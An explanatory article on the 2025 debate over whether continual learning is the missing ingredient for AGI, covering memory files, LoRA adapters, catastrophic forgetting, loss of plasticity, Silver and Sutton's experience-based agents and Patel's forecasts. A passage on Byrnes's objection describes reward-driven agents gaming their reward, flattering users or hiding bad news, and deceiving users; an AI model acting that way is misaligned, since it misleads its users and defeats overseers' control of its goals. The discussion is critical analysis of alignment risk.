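# The 2025 debate over continual learning as the missing ingredient of AGI

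## What continual learning is, and what deployed language models do instead

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. People do this routinely, but artificial neural networks, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), almost completely lack the ability. In 2025 AI researchers and commentators disagreed about how much this gap matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued in June that the inability to learn on the job is the bottleneck, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August that the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas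 predicted a satisfactory solution in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article that collects these positions, also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling existing systems further will produce the same result with no special effort.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on whether continual learning requires a new algorithm or can come from bigger models and better engineering, which advance at a fairly steady pace. Nobody can predict when a missing algorithm will be discovered. Part of the disagreement is over what "learning" means. Transformer uses the word only for changes to a network's weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, defines continual learning as growing competence in a changing world, which can include rewriting an instruction or updating a memory file.

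### From pretraining to fixed weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network influences the others. The weights start random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

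Fine-tuning continues training the pretrained weights on a far smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes complete attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem, the score can simply be whether the final answer is correct.

Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Praising an answer during a chat does not change them. Transformer gives a good reason for this design. If every remark changed the model, malicious users could teach it abuse, and even well-meaning ones could erode its original training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also raised the worry that safety tests run before release may not hold for a model that keeps changing. New knowledge therefore reaches the weights when the developer trains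 an update. Transformer describes such an update as retraining on everything the model already learned plus the new material, which overstates the cost. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* that developers commonly fine-tune an existing model because pretraining is so expensive.

### One correction, and the next morning

Suppose an assistant writes Python code with the os.path module, and the programmer asks it to use pathlib, a newer module for the same job. The request is added to the context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. The model computes each new token from everything in the window, so pathlib becomes more probable in all the code that follows. Researchers call this in-context learning. It takes effect immediately after a single request and doesn't change the model's weights.

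The next morning the programmer opens a new session. The window is empty, the weights are the same as yesterday's, and os.path is back.

A memory feature can change what an assistant does without changing the model. Software around the model saves a line such as "prefers pathlib" and places it in the new context window. The assistant then uses pathlib again, as long as the software saved and retrieved the line. Transformer describes the memory of Anthropic's Claude similarly, as a separate database that the model can consult like an attached file. Anything missing from the saved text is lost, and reasons are easy to leave out. Patel found that Anthropic's programming assistant would often undo an optimization after a summary had omitted the explanation for it.

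*Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information from a conversation survives repeated summarizing. The researchers had one model write ten software-development conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and drew 1,146 test questions from them. A second, small model with 7 billion parameters answered 90.1% correctly with the whole conversation in its context window and 11.8% with none of it. They then summarized the conversation to a sixth of its length, added about 60,000 tokens of later work on the same project, and asked the questions again. Accuracy fell to 43.2% after one round and 36.8% after three.

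The model retained preferences and conventions, such as a preference for pathlib, better than other kinds of knowledge. After three rounds, it still correctly answered 62% of the questions about them, compared with 36.3% for lessons from past errors and 31.5% for facts about the project. However, it could guess almost a third of the preferences without any context. These figures may overstate the loss in current products, which use stronger models and can often search old files. The steep first drop is harder to dismiss, because the same small model had done well with a full context window of about the same length.

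### Where new information can go

The quickest way to give a model new information is to put it in the context window. *You don't need long context* (2026) defines the window's size as the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, and says frontier models usually have about 256,000 or more; several reach one or two million. Using the window's contents takes computation every time, and models use them less reliably as they grow. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median accuracy loss across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the text grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, largely because models made up more answers about things not in the documents.

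*EdgeBench* (2026) compared two versions of Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, one with a context window of 200,000 tokens and the other with one million. Both could keep files and notes outside the window. The version with the larger window led by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 after twelve, so the files and notes did not fully make up for the smaller window.

An external store, whether a text file or a searchable database, has no such limit. People can read it, edit it and give it to another model. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) weighs these advantages against the need to process the whole store for every query when it is one growing file. The model can instead be given only the relevant entries, but then what it sees depends on the quality of the search. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that this quality declines as stale and poor entries accumulate,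 so such a store needs a way to discard entries as well as save them. Whatever it holds still has to pass through the context window to have any effect.

Information can also go into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the originals alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who introduced the method, start from the fact that a network consists largely of matrices, each of which multiplies an input x. Full fine-tuning alters every entry of such a matrix W₀. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

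output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is small. B begins at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes it. If W₀ is a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size found in OpenAI's GPT-3, it has about 151 million entries. With r = 4, A and B together have about 98,000.

Using LoRA, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for one customized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred customized models need 354 gigabytes of storage instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies. One server can also run many adapters side by side, so a personal adapter for each user is at least conceivable. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but trained less efficiently once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

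Dennis and colleagues tried personalizing a model by training a separate adapter for each project. A language model extracted facts from the project's conversations and turned each one into about twenty short practice dialogues for training. With no conversations or summaries in its context window, the adapted model answered 80.4% of the questions correctly, more than double the score after three summaries. But they trained each adapter only once, on all of a project's conversations together, so they did not test how it would perform after a hundred nightly updates.

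*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives some reason for concern on that point. As one adapter learned seven tasks in turn, the model's internal representations of unrelated mathematics and code kept moving further from where they started. Wu measured changes in representations, not loss of knowledge. Updating only a lookup table built into the model kept the change small and stable, but the table learned new tasks less well.

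Adapters are also harder to correct than memory files. One of the example lessons in Dennis and colleagues' paper wrongly states that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(). Deleting that error from a memory file takes a moment, but removing it from an adapter takes more training.

The full weights have the most room for new knowledge, but updating them takes the most computing resources. Training all of GPT-3's weights took 1.2 terabytes of memory, against 350 gigabytes with LoRA, and every separately trained version is another full-sized model to store and serve. In practice, all users share one set of weights, so a single programmer's choice of module hardly belongs there. Even knowledge that everyone could use is hard to add, because training on it can make the network worse at things it already does well.

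### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this damage in 1989, and Roger Ratcliff reported it independently soon after. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the best-known experiment. McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on 17 sums involving two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually.

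French traces the forgetting to shared weights. The same weights encode every sum, which lets the network generalize from one case to another but also means that an adjustment for 2 + 3 changes the answer to 1 + 3. Some setting of the weights may well get both right, but training on the new sums alone provides no signal that would lead to it. The forgetting can be less complete than it appears, since networks that failed every old item sometimes relearned them very quickly, although later experiments found cases where the knowledge really was gone.

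Making language models larger has not stopped them from forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats forgetting as the expected result of fine-tuning a language model, even on a small dataset for relatively few steps. It is less clear whether larger models forget more. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work from 2023 in which forgetting grew as models went from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. But Marek and colleagues compared models that predicted their pretraining text equally well and found that the larger ones forgot less. They attribute this to spare capacity. A network that already stores about as much as it can must overwrite something to take in more, and developers often train small models on very large amounts of text, which brings these models closer to that limit.

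The usual remedy, replay, is to mix old data in with the new. Marek and colleagues write it as a sum:

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on replayed data

Training lowers the total, and a larger λ gives more weight to preserving old behaviour. Outsiders seldom have a model's pretraining data, but a language model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues taught a model of 1 billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, they first had it generate text prompted only by the marker that opens a document. They then penalized any change in its predictions on that text. Forgetting on general-knowledge tests almost disappeared. Training the model to predict text borrowed from another model's pretraining set made forgetting worse, so the form of the penalty matters as well as the data. In a separate test on a smaller model, LoRA learned less than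 ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more.

Developers use replay in practice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an adaptation of the open model Nemotron 3 Super that mixed some of the model's original training data with text generated by the unmodified model. Replay suits updates that a developer prepares over days or weeks. It is less suited to a model that should absorb a correction immediately, because each update has to include retraining on a sample of earlier material.

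Protecting old knowledge can also make it harder to correct when it is wrong. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, methods that held a model close to its earlier predictions accumulated skills steadily but struggled to replace outdated facts. Keeping the weights fixed does not prevent forgetting either. One method in the same comparison repeatedly rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights. It raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain as it rewrote the instructions for biology.

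### Three questions in one dispute

Arguments about continual learning often run together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether models can learn after deployment at all. If saving a note counts as learning, they already do, within the limits of the note store and the context window. If the weights must change, the tools exist, but it is hard to use them repeatedly on messy data from ordinary work without a gradual loss of quality. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would also have to gather its own training data and work out what problem it was trying to solve, neither of which replay does.

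Whether models learn as efficiently as people is a separate question. The model followed the programmer's remark about pathlib after one mention, but only within the context window. To train a fact into an adapter, Dennis and colleagues used about 40 to 60 practice dialogues on each underlying idea and went through the whole set eight times, for a total of several hundred exposures per idea. In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt named this low sample efficiency as one of two main weaknesses of current systems, along with their unreliable judgement of their own work. He thought both were matters of degree and were improving. He also estimated that training runs would soon use thousands of times the computation of a human lifetime. At that scale, a model that learned as much as a person from the same experience and computation would be far more capable than any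 person, so requiring human efficiency means requiring much more than a competent new employee.

The remaining question is whether AGI needs either ability. If AGI means a worker that improves on the job as people do, it requires such learning by definition. Someone who instead means high performance on most tasks, however the system achieves it, can expect developers to reach AGI by training on enough of those tasks in advance. Greenblatt thought that AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners, so AI systems would help invent efficient learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a weaker claim that doesn't depend on how AGI is defined. He said that language models would transform society even if they stayed near their current level and never gained continual learning.

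## April 2025: Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from their own experience

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argued that AI systems should keep learning for as long as they are in use, mainly from the results of their own actions. Their short essay for a forthcoming book, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), contains no new experiments. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize.

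Silver and Sutton argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human-written data that could still improve a strong model. They say progress has demonstrably slowed as a result but give no figures. They also argue that even unlimited human data would not be enough, because a theorem that nobody has proved appears in no dataset, so a system that only imitates people cannot learn it there. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got from one to the other by testing their ideas against the world.

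An improving agent soon outgrows artificial training data made by a fixed procedure. Its own experience can keep pace, since a stronger agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reaches.

### What such an agent would need

Silver and Sutton list four requirements. First, an agent should have one long stream of experience, whereas today's chatbots handle short exchanges and carry little from one to the next. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked. Second, the agent should act and observe in ways other than conversation, such as running code, operating a computer or controlling laboratory equipment.

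Silver and Sutton argue that the agent's rewards should be "grounded", meaning they come from the consequences of its actions. Developers often train language models on people's opinions of answers that no one has acted on yet. An expert can approve a cake recipe by reading it, but a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. If the expert is the judge, the agent can't discover a better recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. Finally, the agent should plan with a world model, an internal model that predicts the effects of its actions, and correct that model whenever a prediction fails.

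None of this strictly requires the weights to change. A footnote in the essay allows an agent to adapt by any means, including through its context window, so an assistant with good enough notes might qualify. Sutton's own view is stricter. In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that in a continual learner new information simply goes into the weights.

The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues later described the training in full in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), and human material plays a larger part in their account.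 They first pretrained a network of 3 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on some 300,000 steps from human proofs. A language model turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these and learned from Lean's checks of its attempts.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Experts had translated AlphaProof's problems into Lean by hand, and each of its three solutions took two to three days.

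AlphaProof spent part of those days on further learning. For a hard problem, it generated many variants and trained on them before trying the original again. Hubert and colleagues report that, on past Olympiad problems, searching for a proof without this extra training solved 43.7%. Training on variants, which used a hundred times as much computation per problem, raised the figure to 53.9%, and a further tenfold increase in computation raised it to 58.3%. A system can therefore improve considerably by changing its weights while in use. But each of these runs started from the same main network, so AlphaProof did not carry knowledge from one hard problem to the next as a continual learner would.

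The example supports the claim that practice can take a system well beyond its human examples when a perfect checker marks every attempt. It is weaker evidence about medicine or business, where no such checker exists. Sutton told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world because an agent can compute the consequences of a mathematical step but has to learn how the physical world responds.

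### Letting users steer the reward

Silver and Sutton sketch a reward that depends on what the user wants, because an agent that only maximizes heart-rate readings or exam marks would make a poor general assistant. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number as the reward. That number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps if the user asked to get fitter, or be an exam result if the user asked to learn Spanish.

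The user would also occasionally say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the reward network. The agent would learn to raise the measured signals, while the system would tune its choice of signals to satisfy the user. A few human comments could then direct much independent learning. Silver and Sutton do not specify how the reward network would learn to weigh the signals, or how much feedback that would take.

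Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone already knows, even in outline, how to make such agents follow instructions or care about human welfare. In *Foom & Doom 2* he adds that programmers write reward functions in code, which cannot express everything they intend, so an agent may satisfy the reward function as written but defeat its purpose. For example, an agent rewarded for its user's step count would earn the same reward if the user shook the pedometer.

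Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this and answer that people can correct a bad reward as they go, much as a manager changes a target that employees have learned to game. In their example, if an agent started turning everything into paperclips, signs of human alarm would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the slowness of real-world experiments to limit how fast such agents improve. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

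Byrnes expects this cycle of watching the agent, adjusting the reward and trying again to fail catastrophically in the end. The disagreement is about whether people will notice the error while they can still fix it. User satisfaction is a weak safeguard because the agent can raise it by flattery or by hiding bad news as easily as by doing good work. One possible reply is that developers will have to stop agents from gaming their rewards anyway, since an agent that cheats on its training tasks never becomes very capable. That would deal with cheating that makes the agent worse at its job, but it offers less protection against an agent that does the job well and deceives its user about something else.

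### How a distant reward can teach an early step

Sutton told Patel that such an agent has four parts. A policy chooses what to do in the current situation. A value function estimates how well things are going by predicting future reward. Perception turns raw sensations into a representation of where the agent is now. A transition model predicts the results of an action, such as moving a leg or flying from California to Edmonton.

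The value function deals with rewards that come late. A chess player learns who won only at the end, but needs to know much sooner whether capturing a piece was a good idea. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton published in 1988, solves this by learning from the change between one prediction and the next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the predicted future reward from the present state s, and V(s′) is the prediction from the state that follows. r is the reward received between the two. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a player rates a position at 0.5 and then captures a piece, reaching a position worth 0.7. Nobody has won yet, so r = 0. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the new value of the first position is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. The rise of 0.2 also makes the policy choose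 the capture more often.

Over repeated games, the final reward affects the values of earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening. For example, in a game that always passes through three positions and ends in a win worth 1, the agent starts with a value of zero for each position and updates that value as it leaves the position.

| After game | Opening | Middle | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
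| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 |

If the wins continue, all three values approach 1.

Patel asked how this could work for someone building a company, who may wait ten years for the payoff. Sutton answered that each sign of progress raises the founder's estimate of success, and that this rise rewards the steps that led to it. But in the table, the first game doesn't change the opening's estimated value. Nobody founds hundreds of companies, so a founder's value function must generalize from other experience to judge progress in a new situation. Sutton said in the same interview that the field has no good methods for this.

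Patel also doubted that a single number could convey everything a new employee picks up about clients and colleagues. Sutton wasn't sure that temporal-difference learning alone would be enough, but pointed to the transition model, which the agent learns from everything it senses. For example, the agent learns something about a client from an angry reply even if no reward comes with it.

### Why learning would never be finished

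Sutton thinks developers can't teach a model everything in advance, because of what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they described it as the claim that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. The world contains other agents, after all, and two equally complex minds cannot each hold a full model of the other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best if it keeps fitting them to the part of the world it is in.

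They apply the same reasoning to simulated training data. Javed gave the example of a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would first have to work out what a good simulation of echo steering looks like, whereas the drone could learn directly from its own flights. When the interviewer pointed out that some self-driving cars train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators.

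The hypothesis that the world is far larger than any agent is hard to dispute. It gives good reason to think that an assistant will always have something left to learn about its user, such as a preference for pathlib. It does not show that the assistant must store this knowledge in its weights, because a line in a memory file is also an approximation of one small part of the world.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

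An agent that learns for years needs a network that keeps its ability to learn, and ordinary networks may lose it. This loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting in that it makes a network worse at learning anything new. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Sutton co-authored, tested for it systematically.

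They used photographs from 1,000 categories to make a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images and was tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder on average, so falling scores would mean that the network was learning less well. Networks that reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks had dropped to about the level of a linear network, one with no hidden layers, or below it by the 2,000th task. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

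The same thing happened in a more realistic setup. A larger network learned to recognize five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to a hundred, while continuing to practise the old ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds it did worse, and by the end it was 5% behind. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using a standard reinforcement learning method. It improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse, and after 20 million it failed on every attempt, although the task had not changed.

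Inside these networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and others had become near-duplicates. Dohare and colleagues reason that a new network learns well partly because its random starting weights give it a wide variety of units to build on, and that long training uses this variety up. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing it. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for working out how to adjust each weight. The new version adds a running score of each unit's usefulness:

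usefulness ← 0.99 × usefulness + 0.01 × |output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

A unit scores low if it is seldom active or if the units after it give its output little weight. The algorithm periodically gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disrupt what the network already does. A grace period protects it from immediate replacement. In the hundred-category test, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, which eliminated the loss of plasticity. In the walking test, the robot kept improving to the end.

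The paper's results don't fully support its broader conclusion that lasting learning requires a random element. In the two-category tasks, a penalty on large weights also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks, without any added randomness. But the penalty was not always enough, since the network that fell behind on a hundred categories already had one.

It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. Dohare and colleagues estimate that a convincing study costs a thousand to ten thousand times as much as training one network, which ruled out models that cost millions of dollars to train once. They also note that the problem may not appear over a small number of tasks. A language model that its developer fine-tunes a few times might never develop it, while an assistant that trained on its user's work every night for years might. Researchers are also still studying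 the cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites rival explanations that include inactive units and changes in the curvature of the error that training is meant to reduce.

The experiments also did not test a way to prevent forgetting. In the two-category test, the network never returned to earlier pairs, and in the hundred-category test it kept training on every category it had learned.

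### OaK, Oak Lab and Silver's company

Sutton has since pursued the programme under the name OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. *The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on one of his talks, describes OaK as an architecture for agents. An option is a course of action with a condition for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. Lecture slides from McGill University give the example of a robot that goes forward if nothing is in its way and stops when something is too close. An agent that can predict where options lead can plan a journey without predicting every step.

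In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game developer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto. According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture is a bet*, the lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data, which is the usual protection against forgetting. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current hardware, because just storing that many weights would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

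Silver and Sutton wrote in their 2025 essay that existing technology, with well-chosen algorithms, was already a strong enough foundation. Sutton now says that deep learning needs fundamentally new ideas, and at Oak Lab's launch he called its current form "weak and inefficient". His long argument against language models in September 2025 also suggests that he thinks existing technology is not enough.

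Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His proposed cure gives every weight its own step size, which the network learns during training, so that most weights hardly move when a new example arrives. Continual backpropagation would also supply new units. The *Nature* results support only continual backpropagation, and they concern plasticity rather than forgetting. Sutton claimed only "a vision and inklings" for the whole design. He also said that nobody had yet built a system that learns a model of its world and then plans with it, but MuZero, a game-playing program that Silver helped to create, did both for chess, Go and Atari games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done so with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

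Silver has left Google DeepMind to found his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company's first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, a record for a European start-up, according to the personal blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

Neither founder of Oak Lab expects to add continual learning to an existing language model. Javed said their algorithms could work at that scale, but only in a model trained with them from the start, because the model has to learn how to learn while it learns everything else. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, which he thinks will deter large companies with products to sell.

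## June 2025: Patel argues that learning on the job is the bottleneck

Dwarkesh Patel reached a conclusion similar to Silver and Sutton's by trying to get language models to help with his podcast, rather than from the theory of reinforcement learning. He published his argument on 2 June 2025 in an essay that the Dwarkesh Podcast site lists as *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Some of his guests expected AGI in two years and others in twenty, and he wanted to say where he stood. He wrote as a user of AI products and made clear that he is not an AI researcher.

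Patel does not lay the argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. Language models already do many office tasks passably, but seldom as well as a good employee.
2. Employees are useful mainly because they improve with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence.
3. Users cannot make a model improve in this way. What it picks up during a session disappears at the end, and written instructions or summaries preserve only part of it.
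4. Nobody has an obvious way to build such learning into current models, so it will probably take more than a few years.

Patel concludes that for some years AI will do parts of white-collar jobs without replacing most of the workers, even if developers collect much more data about those jobs.

### A hundred hours of podcast work

Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast. He asked models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips worth posting on Twitter, and write essays with him one passage at a time. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so language models should be good at them. He rated the results five out of ten.

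Patel was bothered less by a model's first attempt, which might beat an average person's on many tasks, than by its lack of progress afterwards. He could reword the system prompt, the instructions a model receives at the start of every session, but this produced far less improvement than he saw in his editors. They had noticed many small things about what the audience liked and what excited him, and had changed how they worked without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of their job.

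Patel found that a model could learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were all bad. After he rewrote a whole paragraph himself and showed it to the model, its next suggestions could be good. But the model lost what it had learned about his style by the end of the session. Patel expected written summaries of a session to work poorly outside programming, because much of what matters in other fields is never written down.

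Patel compares the way users teach a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play a Charlie Parker piece and fails, so the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become, but Patel says users have no other way to teach a model.

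Patel considered one possible solution, in which a model would turn his feedback into practice problems and train on them with reinforcement learning, perhaps in an environment it had built for itself. He thought this sounded "really hard" and doubted it would work for many different kinds of task.

### The claim that current methods are enough

The essay responds to Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers whom Patel had interviewed in May for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* Douglas told him that reinforcement learning had finally worked for language models, though conclusively only in mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check the answer. He thought it could reach the level of human experts wherever developers could set up a good feedback loop.

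Bricken and Douglas also argued that companies spend so much on white-collar salaries that it would be profitable to collect data on one kind of work after another and train models on it. Bricken said people should expect white-collar work to be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped completely and developers had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Douglas agreed that current algorithms would be enough with the right data. He also thought a "drop-in white collar worker" was very likely within two years and almost certain within five.

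Patel estimated that in the same scenario, where progress stops, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave the example of his own transcripts, which Claude 4 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, could technically rewrite. But it couldn't learn his preferences, so he still paid a person to do it.

Bricken's estimate was about tasks and Patel's was about employment, and a firm can automate most of an employee's tasks but still need the employee for the rest. They also disagree about what a job is. If it is a list of tasks, developers can train a model on each one, but if much of it is knowing how a particular firm works, there may be no data to collect until the model starts the job.

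Douglas and Bricken were closer to Patel on learning than his essay suggests. Douglas told Patel there was no evidence that models learn as efficiently as people. Douglas expected learning on the job to begin within a year or two, and left open whether written notes would be enough or the weights would have to change. He also described a practical obstacle to learning from users' clicks. When Claude suggests code that is 90% right, he often closes the suggestion and copies out what he needs, so a system that learned from his clicks would count the suggestion as a failure.

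Bricken thought people underestimate how much teaching humans need. For example, someone who has never used Photoshop will want to watch a demonstration before editing a photo. He added that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that even a model with 2 trillion weights is small compared with a human brain, which has an estimated 30 to 300 trillion connections. He admitted that he didn't know how to convert between weights and connections.

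### Taxes by 2028, learning like an employee by 2032

Patel made two predictions on which he would accept an even bet. By 2028, an AI system would do the taxes for his small business from start to finish, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on various websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form. By 2032, AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

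He gave three reasons for expecting agents to need until 2028 to do the taxes. An agent may work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, which makes each training attempt expensive. The internet contains plenty of text but few recordings of people using computers. Even simple ideas can take a long time to get working. The method OpenAI used to train o1 to reason through problems with checkable answers looks simple in hindsight, but o1 came out about two years after GPT-4.

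Patel gave another reason in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A thousand copies of an agent can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but this took a lot of human labour at the time.

In his June essay, Patel overstates Douglas and Bricken's confidence about taxes, writing that they predicted a user could simply tell an AI to do their taxes by the end of 2026. In the interview, Douglas was confident only about expense reports and similar paperwork by that date. He repeatedly said that whether AI could complete a full tax return depended on whether someone at an AI company cared enough to work on it. That answer fits Patel's argument quite well, because it suggests that AI needs separate training for each task, which a new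 employee does not.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that he would be inclined to bet on earlier dates for both forecasts, though he wanted the terms of the 2032 bet spelled out. He argued that a tax return breaks down into small steps, such as clicking the right button or classifying a receipt, and that developers can check and train each step separately. He also disagreed with Patel about the history of o1, estimating that most of the two years went into having the idea and committing to it, and only about four months into making it work. His reply addresses Patel's worry about slow feedback better than his worry about data, since developers still need examples of all those small steps.

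Patel had less evidence about on-the-job learning. He saw no obvious way to add it to current models, but he thought seven years was a long time in this field, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

### Why the same argument made him optimistic about the longer run

If copies of one model worked throughout the economy and could combine what they learned, the model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, even if algorithms improved no further. He therefore expected the value of AI to jump suddenly once someone solved continual learning. He still expected some warning, because companies release new features early, so a flawed version would come first.

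When Patel raised this idea in the interview, Douglas said that models could learn a thousand times less efficiently than people and it would still work, because there would be so many of them. Ryan Greenblatt commented under Patel's essay that if efficient learning takes a lot of computation, the jump could be slower than Patel imagined.

Patel also thought the chance of reaching AGI in any given year would be highest in the 2020s and drop sharply afterwards. Developers had been increasing the computation used to train leading models more than fourfold each year. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand, and he expected chips, electricity and money to run short by around 2030. After that, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expected the easier discoveries to run out too. He therefore considered superintelligence in 2028 plausible enough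 to prepare for, but also thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

### Kokotajlo expects automated programmers to speed things up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, commented under Patel's essay that he agreed with most of it. He considered an AI that does taxes from start to finish roughly equivalent to one that programs better than the best human engineers, which he expected in early 2028. Their one serious disagreement was about when AI would learn on the job as humans do. Patel gave this a 50% chance by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave it the same chance by the end of 2028.

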